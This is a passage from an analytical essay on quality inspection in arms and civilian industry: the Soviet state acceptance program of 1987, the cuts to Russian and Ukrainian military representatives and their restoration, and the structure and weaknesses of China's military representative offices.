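Soviet leaders tried several times to bring the discipline of the arms factories into civilian industry. In July 1940 Stalin made V. S. Emel'ianov, a leader of the tank industry, deputy head of a new State Committee on Standards. Harrison and Simonov note that military acceptance became a model for civilian goods in the mid-1980s, under Konstantin Chernenko. His successor, Mikhail Gorbachev, went much further in January 1987, when his government introduced *gospriyomka*, or state acceptance, which put outside inspectors into civilian factories. A former leader of the aircraft industry headed it.

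Military representatives came from outside the factory and worked for the buyer. The gospriyomka inspectors also came from outside, but they worked for the state rather than for the people who would use the tractors and televisions they approved.

### State acceptance in civilian factories

Gosstandart, the state standards committee, ran the program, and its inspectors were independent of the plants where they worked. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), which draws mainly on the Soviet press from January to June of that year, counts some 1,500 enterprises under inspection. These were only 3 percent of Soviet industrial facilities, but many were flagship plants. According to Soviet officials, the program covered a fifth of all industrial output and 60 percent of civilian machinery.

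Rejected goods piled up immediately, and in January and February the backlog awaiting repair averaged 10 to 20 percent of total production. This is the closest figure to a rejection rate that the CIA gives, and it is low compared with what military representatives sometimes refused. But civilian plants were used to customers who took whatever they could get. Industrial output in those two months was lower than a year earlier, and growth for the whole quarter was only 0.6 percent.

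| | Growth planned for 1987 | Actual growth, January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 2.0% | −5.5% |
| Grain combines | −8.9% | −16.0% |
| Television sets | 4.1% | −10.0% |
| Washing machines | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Automobiles | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Plastics | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Cement | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Inspection probably explains much of the shortfall in machinery and appliances, the program's main targets. The winter was severe and the railways were congested, but bad weather would presumably have hurt cement at least as much as televisions. Inspection can't explain everything, since plastics also fell well behind and inspected carmakers kept to their plan.

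Workers lost pay when goods failed inspection, because bonuses made up a large part of their earnings and plants withheld them. The head of one work brigade wrote to his minister that average pay had dropped by 30 percent, that 20 people had retired in two months, and that dozens more had applied for jobs elsewhere. Gorbachev said that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 percent of their wages, though he insisted that they were not complaining. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages. Employees at an instrument plant in Kazakhstan refused to work in March after none of their truck scales passed.

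Inspection did some good. At one plant, workers began consulting written standards for certain products after ignoring them for ten years. Factories that had never owned basic measuring instruments built or borrowed some. Inspectors also became troubleshooters, because managers wanted to know why their goods had failed. A few plants brought in better machinery. In April 1988 an article in *Standarty i kachestvo* (*Standards and Quality*), a journal sympathetic to such results, reported fewer complaints about quality. The article is listed in JPRS's *USSR* (1988), a US government series of translations.

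By the spring of 1987 many plants had found ways around the inspectors. One delayed its checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. Managers at at least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then shipped the goods made that evening. One director reused old acceptance stamps on rejected goods. In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, and then straight to stores. Soviet law made managers liable for repeatedly releasing defective goods but had no penalty for evading inspection.

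Other plants obtained easier standards. The Vitebsk television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they recorded. An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents in about five months. Rejections fell by 20 percent in the second quarter, and the CIA suspected that easier standards accounted for much of the recovery in output. Its analysts could not tell whether Moscow had quietly decided to relax the program or the program's opponents had gradually weakened it.

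### Scarce supplies and the missing customer

Harrison and Simonov blame gospriyomka's failure on scarcity, since not every factory could have the arms plants' first claim on skilled people and good materials. Events in 1987 support their point about materials. Most suppliers to the inspected plants were not inspected themselves, and many of the "temporary" exemptions went to plants that had to work with poor materials or obsolete machines. Some gospriyomka inspectors responded by rejecting incoming parts, as military representatives did at arms plants. The CIA thought this might create "pockets of quality", but warned that suppliers might send their worst goods to factories that had no inspectors. Rejecting bad steel gets a factory better steel only if the supplier improves or another factory takes the bad batch. The government planned to bring another 727 enterprises into the program in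 January 1988, nearly half of them suppliers to plants already in it, but these enterprises also depended on suppliers of their own.

Scarcity doesn't explain every defect, though. In March 1987 *Pravda* reported that a Moscow woman had saved for three years to buy a color television, only to find that its legs were of different lengths and its screen went blank after an hour and a half. The set carried a state inspection stamp. Better materials might have prevented the screen failure, but anyone who had stood the set on a table would have noticed the uneven legs. A party journal attributed only 20 percent of quality problems to workers and the rest to how management organized production, which a better allocation of steel would not have fixed.

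The program also had little time to work. Plants that tried it in 1986 needed four to seven months to recover, while the leadership had expected two or three. A year after the army created its modern representatives, most of the shells and cartridges that arms factories produced were still rejects, but the army kept the system in place. Seven months of trouble in 1987 are therefore weak evidence about what a more patient government might have achieved with the program.

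Gospriyomka's inspectors also had less reason than military representatives to resist pressure to accept bad goods. Harrison and Simonov observe that Soviet officials did not use most of what factories made, so they knew and cared less about its quality. A military representative who accepted a bad aircraft might hear from the pilots, even if he dismissed what they told him. Television buyers could write to *Pravda*, but they had no similar contact with Gosstandart's inspectors.

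Gosstandart did not need the tractors, so its inspector did not face the pressure that the air force's purchasing chief put on people who complained about aircraft in 1939. But the state that employed him had also set the tractor plant's output target and had not lowered it. Soviet press reports hinted that inspectors eased their standards in March so that struggling plants could meet their quarterly plans. Some inspectors lost their jobs for "poor moral standards", which the CIA took to mean bribery. At one plant, workers sent the same faulty scales back to an inspector four times in a day until he passed them.

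Inspection by the buyer can also fail. In Soviet construction after 1936, the organization that had ordered a building certified the work before a bank paid for it. Harrison and Simonov found that these customers tended to join the builders in hiding broken contracts and inflating costs. The bank's officials could check only the paperwork because they lacked the resources to visit sites. Both the army and these customers were spending the state's money, but soldiers could die if the army bought bad weapons. A customer's inspector is therefore useful mainly where the customer will suffer for a bad purchase.

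Some of Gorbachev's supporters wanted customers, rather than inspectors, to control quality. One economic correspondent said at a public lecture in March 1987 that the purchaser was the best control over production, and the audience applauded when he called gospriyomka a retreat from reform. Gosstandart's chairman, Georgiy Kolmogorov, partly agreed, saying that the market should eventually regulate most quality but state acceptance would still be needed where a monopoly left consumers no choice. Arms buyers usually face such a monopoly.

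### Russia's cuts and the order to reverse them

Russia kept its military representatives after 1991, though estimates of their number differ. FFI (2013), a study by Norway's defense research institute, puts the Soviet peak at about 10,000 officers and nearly as many civilians. It cites an estimate by Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who had advised the aircraft maker MiG, that 7,500 officers remained in 2009. A major plant then had 50 to 70 of them, compared with 80 to 100 in Soviet times.

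That year the defense minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, proposed keeping only about 1,500 officers. Teams would travel between plants and check finished products. Inspectors would no longer have been permanently present on the shop floor and would have lost most of their chance to see how a weapon was made. Serdyukov had to withdraw the plan, but in April 2011 a new directive ordered the service cut by half.

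Accounts differ on how many representatives remained. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The 'Magician,' the 'Mace' and the Russian Defense Industry (Part One)* says the ministry cut them from 25,000 to 7,500. Interfax-AVN's *Russian armed forces to have 25,000 representatives in defense industry* reports that Ivan Kharchenko, a senior official of the government's Military Industrial Commission, put the number left at 6,500. These figures may include civilians, while Bykov's covers only officers. If there were still about as many civilians as officers in 2009, the total was some 15,000, and halving it would leave 7,500. On that guess, Serdyukov cut the service by roughly half, and much of the fall from the Soviet level came before the 2011 directive.

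Serdyukov had a case for cuts, since the ministry wanted fewer officers overall and wanted those who stayed to do military work. The Russian analyst Andrei Rezchikov added that many inspectors were more loyal to the firms that housed them than to the ministry. In 1938 the Soviet defense minister had forbidden representatives to accept flats from factories, but this dependence persisted more than 70 years later. Bykov also said that earnings from export contracts now paid for most of the system. That saved the ministry money, but it made the inspectors' funding depend on the industry's sales.

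The political leadership turned against the cuts in 2012. Vladimir Putin complained in August about the "liquidation" of military acceptance, and Serdyukov lost his post in November. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister for the arms industry, then called for 25,000 representatives. FFI describes this as more than double the Soviet peak, but the 25,000 covers all personnel and the Soviet figure covers only officers. If Soviet civilian staff are included, 25,000 is about a quarter above FFI's figure for the peak. Putin ordered the restoration, and the chairman of parliament's defense committee told Interfax-AVN that the selection of officers was "in full swing". Neither the order nor the recruitment drive shows how many of the 25,000 posts the ministry filled.

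Kharchenko also said that representatives and company executives would be "jointly accountable" for quality. Under the Soviet statutes, the producer was responsible for quality and the representative only verified the work. Joint accountability might make an inspector more careful before he accepts a weapon, but once he has accepted it, he has a reason to hide any defect because he would share the blame.

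### What happened to Russian quality

The best available measure is the number of formal complaints the defense ministry made about goods it had received. The ministry made more than 6,800 in 2010, up 20 percent from 2009, and 7,100 in 2011, up 3 percent, according to Naval Today's *Defense Ministry Marks Continuous Quality Degradation of Russian Military Products* (2012). Alexander Sukhorukov, a deputy defense minister, took the rise as proof that quality was getting worse.

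Most of the increase in complaints came in 2010, before the order to halve the service, so the 2011 cut does not explain it very well. Russia was also spending much more on defense, and an army that buys more weapons will have more to complain about even if their quality stays the same. A 2007 change in the representatives' instructions is at least as plausible a cause as the cut. FFI reports that the change gave them less direct responsibility for the quality of finished goods and more work on prices.

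After a series of failed space launches in 2011, Serdyukov conceded part of the criticism, telling the newspaper *Rossiyskaya gazeta* that the ministry had not given military acceptance "the due attention" (translation by the blog Russian Defense Policy). He promised the inspectors better training, incentives and equipment. But launches kept failing after the government had ordered the inspectors back. In July 2013 a Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites blew up shortly after liftoff, apparently because a technician had installed a sensor upside down. The new inspectors may not have been in place by then, and one rocket is little evidence about the whole arms industry. But the failure shows that an order to hire inspectors could be expected to change what factories produced only slowly.

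The ministry also tried to make firms police themselves. From 2012, companies applying for an arms production license had to prove that they had a working quality management system, Naval Today reports. Firms that broke the rules on defense production faced new fines of up to 1 million rubles. In 2009, military prosecutors had stopped the purchase of 280 million rubles' worth of defective parachutes for the airborne forces. The maximum fine would have been about a third of one percent of that amount.

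The chief military prosecutor suggested that the representatives at the parachute factory had looked away, and "not without compensation". FFI thinks bribery is probably as much of a problem now as in Soviet times. It cites a case from the early 1930s in which factory no. 22 in Moscow repeatedly gave two representatives gifts and money, then supplied defective bombers. Markevich and Harrison had found only one specific case of bribery in the archives, so the practice was somewhat more common than their study suggests, at least before the army banned such rewards in 1934.

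Some Russian military representatives have recently been convicted of taking large bribes. In October 2026 a St. Petersburg court sentenced Andrei Maksimychev, a former department head at the defense ministry's 127th military representation, to nine years in a penal colony for taking a bribe of 6.6 million rubles, according to the state media outlet RT (*Экс-главу военпредства в Петербурге осудили на девять лет за взятку*, 2026).

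That month, judges in Moscow suspended a seven-year sentence for Viacheslav Portyannikov, a go-between in a case about defective body armor. He had passed bribes to defense ministry officials for accepting goods and later testified against other defendants, according to Нещименко (2026), in *Суд назначил условный срок фигуранту по делу о поставке бракованных бронежилетов*. Those officials may or may not have been military representatives. Prosecutions on this scale can mean more bribery or a more determined effort to catch it, and two cases are too few to tell which.

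### Ukraine's inherited inspectors

Ukraine also took over the Soviet system, and placed defense ministry representatives in both state-owned and private arms plants. The country's corruption prevention agency, NAZK, argues in its analysis for the 2023–2025 anti-corruption program that these officials had far too much discretion. They approved the calculations that set a weapon's cost, and so had a say in the company's finances as well as its products. The agency says firms added the expected cost of bribes to their prices.

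Soviet factories had kept military representatives away from cost data, and the army overpaid because nobody checked the figures. According to NAZK, the Ukrainian ministry overpaid for nearly the opposite reason, because officials who can approve prices can take bribes for doing so. The agency's evidence for this is weak. It cites three investigations, none of which is plainly a case of a firm paying an inspector. A former head of the 615th military representation was investigated for fraud and forgery, a defense ministry official for trying to bribe an auditor, and a former head of a main military representation for negligence.

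A 2020 law on defense procurement began to move Ukraine away from this system. It lets the buyer choose among several ways of assuring quality, depending on how risky the product or the supplier is. In November 2022 the government adopted a plan based on NATO practice. Under the plan, the supplier takes full responsibility for quality and must run a quality management system that meets NATO's AQAP standards. State inspectors check that system and intervene in production only where they see a particular risk.

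Soviet law had also made the producer responsible for quality, without much effect. The larger change is that the state relies more on the supplier's own controls. A modern firm's quality managers answer to its directors, as the Soviet OTK chiefs did. The modern managers may have more backing than the OTK chiefs if the firm can lose its certificate and customers, but that threat is weak when an army at war needs every shell a plant can make.

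In 2021 the cabinet made the defense ministry the authority for quality assurance under the new system, and the ministry set up a department for it. NAZK also objected to this, arguing that giving one ministry all the powers of control left room for abuse. It proposed a new authority whose heads would have to win their posts in open competition.

Russia's experience with a separate purchasing agency suggests how hard this could be. In 2006 Moscow created Rosoboronpostavka to sign arms contracts on the ministry's behalf, but the military and security agencies resisted handing over their purchasing. By 2010 it bought little more than firearms. It became powerful that summer, after Defence Minister Serdyukov accepted it on condition that it answer to him. The agency had needed the customer's support to get any work at all, and FFI concludes that the attempt to put an independent body between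 the ministry and industry had failed.

Defective Ukrainian mortar rounds reached the front in 2024, two years after the government adopted its plan for NATO-style quality assurance. Military representatives were still accepting ammunition at the plant. If the security service is right that two officials of the military representation there knowingly passed bad rounds, they may have done so for bribes, or because the army was desperately short of ammunition, as many Soviet representatives had done.

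## China's military representative offices: origins, structure and duties

Russia and Ukraine inherited their military representatives from the Soviet Union. China introduced its own in the 1950s, while it was building an arms industry with Soviet help, and still stations them at arms factories and research institutes.

### Origins and the Soviet model

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), began using liaison personnel to get supplies from civilians in 1927. Puska and colleagues treat the military representatives as a more formal version of this arrangement. After the communists won the civil war in 1949, the PLA sent military personnel to its new military regions and to individual weapons factories.

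There is good reason to think that China modeled its military representative system on the Soviet one, although Puska and colleagues do not mention a Soviet model. Cheung (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System*, finds that China copied the institutions of its defense industry from the Soviet Union, including a strict separation between the factories and the armed forces that used their weapons. A military separated from its suppliers in this way needs its own people in the factories to see what they are doing.

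Soviet specialists also knew Chinese arsenals firsthand. According to the CIA's *Inspection of Arsenals by Soviet Experts* (1951), Soviet experts flew to Chongqing in June 1951 with a vice minister of heavy industry and a technical chief from the PLA's ordnance department. The Soviets had supervised machinery repairs there the year before. The Chinese navy's official history, translated in JPRS's *China Today* (1990), calls purchases from the Soviet Union "especially significant" in the navy's early years and has a section on learning from the Soviet navy.

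The PLA therefore had Soviet examples to draw on, but we don't know from this who decided to put representatives in the factories or what rules they first followed. Poland copied the Soviet representatives along with the rest of the Soviet arms system, and China may well have done the same. But the PLA could also have created the post independently, since any army that bought from state factories without competitors would have had the Soviet army's reasons for inspecting the factories. The rules China issued in 2006 resemble the Soviet statutes, but they came after half a century of revisions to whatever the PLA first adopted. The PLA probably copied the post itself, but it is much less clear how many of the Soviet rules it copied too.

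### Suspension, restoration and the written rules

The PLA suspended the military representative system during the Cultural Revolution and restored it in the late 1970s. The navy seems to have begun rebuilding its oversight of shipyards a little earlier. According to Allen's *PLA Navy Equipment Department and Support Department* (2025), the navy set up a department in 1974 to supervise research, repairs and the inspection of ships under construction.

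*A New Direction for China's Defense Industry* (2005), from the American research institute RAND, gives a later starting date. It states that the PLA had used representative offices for 20 years, which would place their origin in the mid-1980s. RAND may have been counting from the first military procurement regulations, which it dates to the same period.

In June 1987 the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, jointly issued regulations on the quality of military products. In 1990 the commission added rules on managing weapons and equipment. According to RAND, the sheer number of regulations that followed caused much confusion in military purchasing.

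In October 2002 Jiang Zemin, the commission's chairman, signed new regulations meant to standardize procurement. The Chinese press announced them, but the government did not publish the text. From December 2003 the government issued five sets of more detailed provisions on purchasing plans, contracts, purchasing methods, centralized buying and checks on whether a manufacturer was qualified to supply the PLA.

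Detailed instructions for the representatives appear in a set of military standards that were issued on May 17, 2006, and took effect that October. The most important is the General Armament Department's *Procedures for Inspection and Acceptance of Equipments* (2006). It merged three standards from 1997 and 1999 that had separately covered finished products, parts, and stopping and resuming acceptance.

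### Who commands the representatives

Harrison and Simonov describe Soviet military acceptance as a way of containing conflicts of interest between the army and industry. In China before 1998, much of that conflict took place inside one agency, the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND), which employed both soldiers and civilians. COSTIND helped run the arms companies and strongly influenced what the PLA bought from them. As a result, RAND reports, the PLA sometimes had to buy weapons it did not need and could not use.

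In 1998 China's leadership separated weapons procurement from weapons production. It made the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) a civilian regulator with no procurement money, and in April created the General Armament Department (GAD) to buy the PLA's weapons and manage them until they were retired.

The GAD supervised production through regional military representative bureaus, which managed the military representative offices. Most offices were at major arms plants. RAND cites a report of one factory with seven representatives. That is close to the average of nine inspection staff per factory in wartime Yaroslavl, but one factory is weak evidence of staffing across China.

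The GAD commanded only some of the representatives. The navy, the air force and the Second Artillery, which operated China's missiles, had their own networks, as did the PLA's general staff and logistics departments. Cheung writes that the GAD managed equipment mainly for the ground forces, the armed police, the militia and some space programs. The forewords to the 2006 standards show how the networks overlapped. The GAD's representative bureau in Shenyang drafted the standard on shipping equipment from the factory, while an air force bureau in the same city drafted the one on imported weapons.

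A large weapon could involve many offices, because its main contractor and subcontractors each had representatives. The 2006 standards made the office at the main contractor responsible for coordinating the others on matters such as repairs after delivery. They also required inspection level by level, so a component had to pass before it went into the finished weapon.

At the start of 2016, a new armament department under the Central Military Commission replaced the GAD. This was part of a broader move from powerful general departments to a larger commission staff. According to a publication from the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2019), that move was logical but did not guarantee better results.

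The clearest evidence of who has commanded representatives since then comes from the navy. Its Equipment Department remained at navy headquarters after the reorganization and, Allen reports, still runs regional bureaus, with offices in cities with important arms factories and research institutes. A US Navy handbook listed such bureaus under the same department in 2007. Naval representatives therefore seem to have answered to the same headquarters department before and after 2016.

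That department also has separate bureaus for submarines, surface ships, aviation equipment and ordnance, as well as a bidding center and a bureau that manages tests. So the same organization needs new submarines and decides, through its inspectors, whether to accept them.

The regional commands that would use the ships in war do not control the inspectors. The 2016 reorganization merged the equipment and logistics departments of the navy's regional forces into support departments, and the joint theater commands have no equipment department. A captain who receives a bad ship can complain but has no authority over the representative who accepted it, just as a Soviet pilot had none over the representative who accepted a bad aircraft.

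### Bidders, designs and prices

A Chinese representative's work can begin before there is a contract. Bureaus acting under the authority of the service that will use the equipment decide which companies may bid to make it. Representatives review each company's record of fulfilling contracts, research and production capacity, quality management and after-sales support. They also supervise how bidders choose parts suppliers.

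The power to exclude companies from bidding matters less for major weapons. If only one company builds destroyers, for example, representatives can hardly exclude it. Cheung found that the PLA usually gave contracts for major weapons to a few state corporations without competition, and put out to tender only support equipment such as logistics supplies.

During development, the bureaus organize quality control and take part in demonstrations of new equipment and in design reviews. Puska and colleagues mention rare cases in which representatives developed and tested new equipment themselves, or found and corrected major manufacturing faults. They consider this a promising direction, though a representative who did this would later inspect work that was partly his own.

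Representatives are also supposed to understand the price of each product and the finances behind it. This matters because, by Cheung's account, China long priced weapons at their actual cost plus a 5 percent profit, so a company earned more when its costs rose. A company would earn 5 million yuan on a radar that cost 100 million to make, but 6 million if it let the cost rise to 120 million. Anyone checking the price therefore has to ask whether the costs were necessary as well as whether the company really incurred them.

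Soviet rules had allowed a smaller markup of 3 percent, but based it on planned costs to avoid this problem. At a 2009 meeting, the PLA, the finance ministry and China's planning agency concluded that the Chinese system was holding back weapons development. In early 2014 the GAD announced an expansion of trials in which officials examine prices throughout a project instead of after the purchase.

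### Inspection and acceptance

During production, representatives monitor quality and try to keep deliveries on schedule. A guide issued with the 2006 standards describes 21 statistical methods for this work. One is the control chart, which plots repeated measurements of a product so that an inspector can see when a process is going wrong. In principle, a representative can use the chart to catch a worn machine before it spoils a whole batch.

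The acceptance standard requires the factory's own inspectors to pass finished goods before the military representative inspects them. The head of the factory's inspection department signs a form listing the quantity, the contract number and the results. The representative checks that the paperwork, test equipment and conditions meet the rules. If they do not, he can refuse to begin the inspection, but must give his reasons in writing.

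He then inspects the goods independently. Where a separate test would be impractical, he may test them together with the factory, but he still has to reach his own conclusion. He judges them against the contract, the approved drawings and technical documents, and any standards the two sides have agreed. He may have to rely heavily on the drawings, because contracts can lack detail. Analysts told Cheung that a contract for a complex weapon could be only one or two pages long, and Cheung describes such contracts as vague about quality, price and schedule.

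The representative takes samples from a batch and tests them in groups, then checks the packaging. If any group fails, he returns the batch. The factory may present it again after finding and correcting the cause, but only as many times as the product's specification allows. In early 1934 the Tula gun factory presented its carbines to Soviet representatives almost eight times each. A limit on attempts makes it harder for a factory to wear down an inspector this way, provided the limit is low.

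When a batch passes, the factory, its top manager, the representative office and its chief representative all sign or stamp the certificate. When the representative makes a final decision to reject a batch, he must report it promptly. If the factory objects, or asks the PLA to accept goods that depart from the specification, the regional bureau or the equipment authority above it decides.

A representative office must also suspend acceptance in some cases, such as when the factory's quality system has broken down, a serious defect remains unexplained, or a product's last ten batches have all needed stricter sampling than normal. The office then asks the bureau or the equipment authority to approve a formal stop, and it needs their approval again to resume. If the factory does not fix the problem in time, the office can ask the bureau or authority to end the contract.

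China has applied similar rules abroad. It bought destroyers from Russia in the 1990s and took delivery of the first, the *Hangzhou*, at a St. Petersburg shipyard in December 1999, according to Xinmin Weekly (2021). Under the 2006 standard on imported equipment, the acceptance team should not normally settle a quality problem by accepting a discount or lowering the requirements. If the supplier asks for a concession, the team cannot take delivery until the equipment authority has answered.

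### Release, delivery and repairs

Accepted equipment may sit at the factory for some time, so a representative inspects it again before it leaves. He checks the equipment itself, its packaging, its maintenance records, and storage conditions such as temperature and humidity. These checks could catch damp packaging like that of the Ukrainian mortar rounds. If he finds a serious problem, he must hold the shipment and report the problem.

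The unit receiving the equipment does its own checks at the handover, with the representative and factory staff present. A photograph in Xinmin Weekly shows a representative and a shipyard official signing the papers for a warship.

After delivery, the representative office supervises the factory's training of troops and its supply of manuals, spare parts and repairs, and makes sure the factory fixes defects free of charge during the warranty period. It must also work with the factory to collect information from the units using the equipment, and encourage the factory to visit those units.

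This gives the office a link to the troops, but five years after the standards took effect, Puska and colleagues found it unclear whether or how operational units could influence production. The office also has the same reason as its Soviet counterpart to play down complaints about weapons it has accepted.

Some representatives are responsible for idle factories, where China keeps certain arms production lines in reserve. A representative must inspect each line at least once a year, checking the machines, the technical documents and whether the key workers on the register are still there. Soviet representatives had a related duty to check their factories' preparations for war.

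### How the Chinese office compares with the Soviet one

On paper, both Soviet and Chinese representatives could refuse defective goods, and factories in both countries could appeal to higher authorities. The Soviet statute of 1939 let a representative stop acceptance and, if necessary, production. The Chinese acceptance standard covers only acceptance, and a formal stop needs approval from above, which gives officials who want the weapons a chance to keep deliveries going. Resuming acceptance also needs approval, which protects the representative because a factory manager cannot get deliveries restarted by persuading him alone. The standard requires him to suspend acceptance in listed circumstances, so a manager would find it harder to accuse him of acting out of spite.

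Soviet and Chinese military representatives have different reporting lines, but neither system made them independent of the customer. A Soviet representative answered to a purchasing administration in Moscow that bought one class of weapon, whereas a Chinese representative answers to a regional bureau that may oversee factories making many kinds of products. The bureau also manages procurement contracts and belongs to the organization that wants the equipment.

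Chinese representatives have a larger role in prices and contracts than Soviet ones did. Soviet representatives had the right to check costs, though factories often kept the figures from them, but they did not decide who could compete for an order. Chinese representatives help choose the bidders, and the equipment authority can authorize an office to sign contracts for repairs and other support. A company that may need the representative's approval for its next bid has more reason to listen to him, but also more reason to bribe him, as Ukraine's anti-corruption agency argued about officials who approved prices there. If a company he approved does poor work, he also has to admit his own mistake to reject it.

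The Soviet statute of 1930 dealt only with factories, but by the 1980s military representatives were also working in research institutes and design bureaus. Chinese representatives now work in research institutes too, and their formal duties include design reviews.

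## Why Chinese representatives have struggled to act independently

The 2006 military standards gave Chinese representatives work at every stage of a weapon's life, from bidding to warranty repairs. Five years later, Puska and colleagues found that the representatives were still weak, partly because their job was so broad. The PLA was asking people with little training to judge bidders, prices, designs and finished weapons.

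Some of the causes in this account made representatives dependent on the factory, while others only made them bad at their work. The account contains no figures or factory names, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it did.

### The weaknesses of 2011

Factories often controlled the representatives' day-to-day operations, which was the most direct threat to their independence. Puska and colleagues do not explain what this control involved, but a factory that sets its inspector's schedule can largely decide what he sees and when. He can still refuse the finished goods, but he may know little about how the factory made them.

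Many representatives also lacked the technical education to understand the increasingly complex equipment they inspected. The PLA often recruited them straight from civilian and military colleges, and some offices hired student interns. Many had never learned the basics of procurement management and had few chances to study after they started the job. This is mainly a problem of competence, but it also makes representatives less independent, because one who cannot interpret a test result has to ask the factory's engineers what it means. The Soviet army had the same trouble finding engineers in 1930 and later eased it with better pay. According to Puska and colleagues, the PLA had no effective way to attract or keep qualified people.

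Representatives often spent decades moving between inspection posts until they retired, without ever serving in an operational unit. They therefore knew little about how troops used the weapons, which further reduced their competence. Puska and colleagues think this lack of military experience also made them easier for factory staff to corrupt and manipulate. They don't explain why, but an officer who has served on a ship may well find it harder to pass a bad pump than one who has only met the people who make pumps. Spending a whole career in inspection probably also made representatives less independent of the customer, though Puska and colleagues don't argue this. A representative whose promotions all come from the equipment branch has good reason not to annoy the officials there who want the weapons delivered.

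The services and several headquarters each ran their own representatives. They often sent representatives to departments unrelated to their work or gave them duties that someone else already had. This wasted skilled people, so it mainly reduced competence. Overlap could even protect independence from the supplier, but only if two inspectors check the same thing, so that the factory has to win over both. Even then, each may take less care if he knows the other is checking.

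Puska and colleagues regard the lack of a joint inspection corps as the overarching problem. A joint corps could move inspectors among many more factories before they grew too close to any one factory. If the General Armament Department (GAD) ran the corps, though, it would still belong to the buyer.

Factories that delivered late or over budget faced few consequences, so contract terms often went unenforced. This would have hampered even a skilled and honest inspector. Enforcement was weak partly because the PLA began using contracts with its suppliers only in the late 1980s, on a trial basis, and these were administrative documents with little legal force (Cheung 2019, *Keeping Up with the Jundui*).

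The PLA also could not easily buy elsewhere. In 1999 the government tried to create competition by splitting the corporations that monopolized each branch of the arms industry, but the halves specialized in different products and hardly competed. The two aviation companies merged again in 2008. A representative who refused a fighter was therefore often refusing the only one of its kind the air force could get. This weakened his independence from the air force, which might suffer from the refusal as much as the factory did.

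The PLA's commercial businesses had also corrupted procurement and left what Puska and colleagues call "a stain on the military representative system in particular". According to *Corruption and PLA Generals* (Gunnell, 2026), the PLA did not announce until 2018 that it had ended more than 100,000 for-profit programs, some of them in equipment repair.

### The navy's pilot program

In March 2010 the Central Military Commission ordered the navy to test a comprehensive reform of procurement and of its military representatives. The pilot officially began a year later and was due to finish by the end of 2011. The commission wanted specialized offices for buying equipment, evaluating bids, managing quality, and auditing and negotiating contracts. Each representative would oversee one part of the process instead of working in a factory and overseeing several.

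If the navy wanted a new radar under the old arrangement, the same office might help to vet the manufacturer, review the design, check the price and test the finished set. The pilot would give each of these jobs to different specialists, some of whom would work away from the factory.

This should have made the representatives more competent, since each had less to learn. It should also have made them more independent of the supplier, because a factory cannot run the daily work of someone in another building. And the person who tested the radar would not be the one who had approved its manufacturer. But, as with Russia's 2009 plan for traveling teams, such specialists see less of how a weapon is made.

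The pilot did little to make the specialists independent of the customer, because they would still have worked for the organization that wanted the radar. The same was true of two centers that the PLA set up in March 2011 for a one-year trial, one to audit procurement and one to appraise it. They were to follow projects from early research to production, concentrating on the nearly 10,000 that mattered most to the military. General Chang Wanquan, the head of the GAD, led the group in charge of the reforms, but the group could apparently only send "requests" for help to other branches of the GAD.

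Puska and colleagues, writing in September 2011 before the pilot had finished, expected that if it worked, the PLA would extend it to all the services and perhaps give every representative the same duties and standards. After the 2016 reorganization, however, each service put its representative offices under its own equipment department (Liao and Arostegui 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*), so the PLA did not create a single joint corps.

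Some of the navy's specialist offices may have survived. Its Equipment Department now has a bidding center similar to one of the offices the commission asked for, but the center could have another origin. Its existence also doesn't show whether specialists rejected more bad equipment than the old representatives had.

### Civilian inspectors and new rules

Liao and Arostegui report that after 2016 the services had chronic shortages of staff and technical expertise, heavy workloads and rapid turnover. The complaint in 2011 had been that representatives never left, and an inspector who stays for decades may grow too close to the factory. With rapid turnover, inspectors may leave before they understand what the factory makes. The PLA may well have had both problems at once, in different offices.

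The services filled many posts with contract civilians, who wear uniforms but are not soldiers. By 2022 they made up roughly 80 percent of Chinese representatives. In 1942, civilians made up nine-tenths of the Soviet artillery administration's acceptance staff, but that figure covers the whole staff, not just representatives.

Many of the Chinese civilians come straight from private companies and know little about military rules or security. Even state media have called for their "retraining" in "military and political foundations". Liao and Arostegui treat this as a risk, though people from industry might be better at judging equipment than the new graduates of 2011. But they might also have friends at the firms they inspect, or hope to work there later.

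Liao and Arostegui think civilian representatives are least effective in private firms, which have less influence than state corporations and understand military regulations less well. But a firm with little influence should also be easier to refuse. The ten state corporations that dominate the arms industry are harder to confront because their executives rank as vice ministers and have great influence over procurement officials. That influence often results in contracts with vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines. If a contract doesn't set a minimum range for a radar, for example, a representative can't refuse the radar for falling short of it.

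Suppliers have also taken part in the military's purchasing. A unit of the PLA's former Strategic Support Force used a procurement agent, China Far East International Tendering, that presented itself as a civilian contractor but was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, one of the ten corporations. The connection drew attention in 2024, when a major leak of classified information implicated the agent.

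Several new rules have addressed quality, including regulations on testing from around 2022 that gave the PLA the final decision on new weapons. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told the South China Morning Post that this was because the PLA "are the weapon consumers".

In February 2025 the state news agency Xinhua announced that Xi Jinping had signed revised regulations on military equipment research, which took effect on March 1. Their 49 articles cover quality control, costs and acceptance procedures, and include detailed rules on accountability (*Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research*, 2025). Xinhua's summary does not mention military representatives or explain who can overrule a representative's refusal to accept equipment, so it is hard to tell whether the regulations made representatives more independent. The regulations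 also deal more with research, where a representative has to judge a design, than with routine production.

The PLA revised its "inspection" regulations at about the same time, but these concern party discipline, not weapons (Morris and Gao, 2025, *PLA Watch #2*).

In December 2025 the Equipment Development Department, which had replaced the GAD, issued ethical norms for everyone who works with military equipment. Gunnell reports that the norms require procurement to be "fair" and evaluation to be "objectively impartial". But the department itself buys weapons, and its own former directors were by then a large part of the problem.

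### What the authorities have said about the purges

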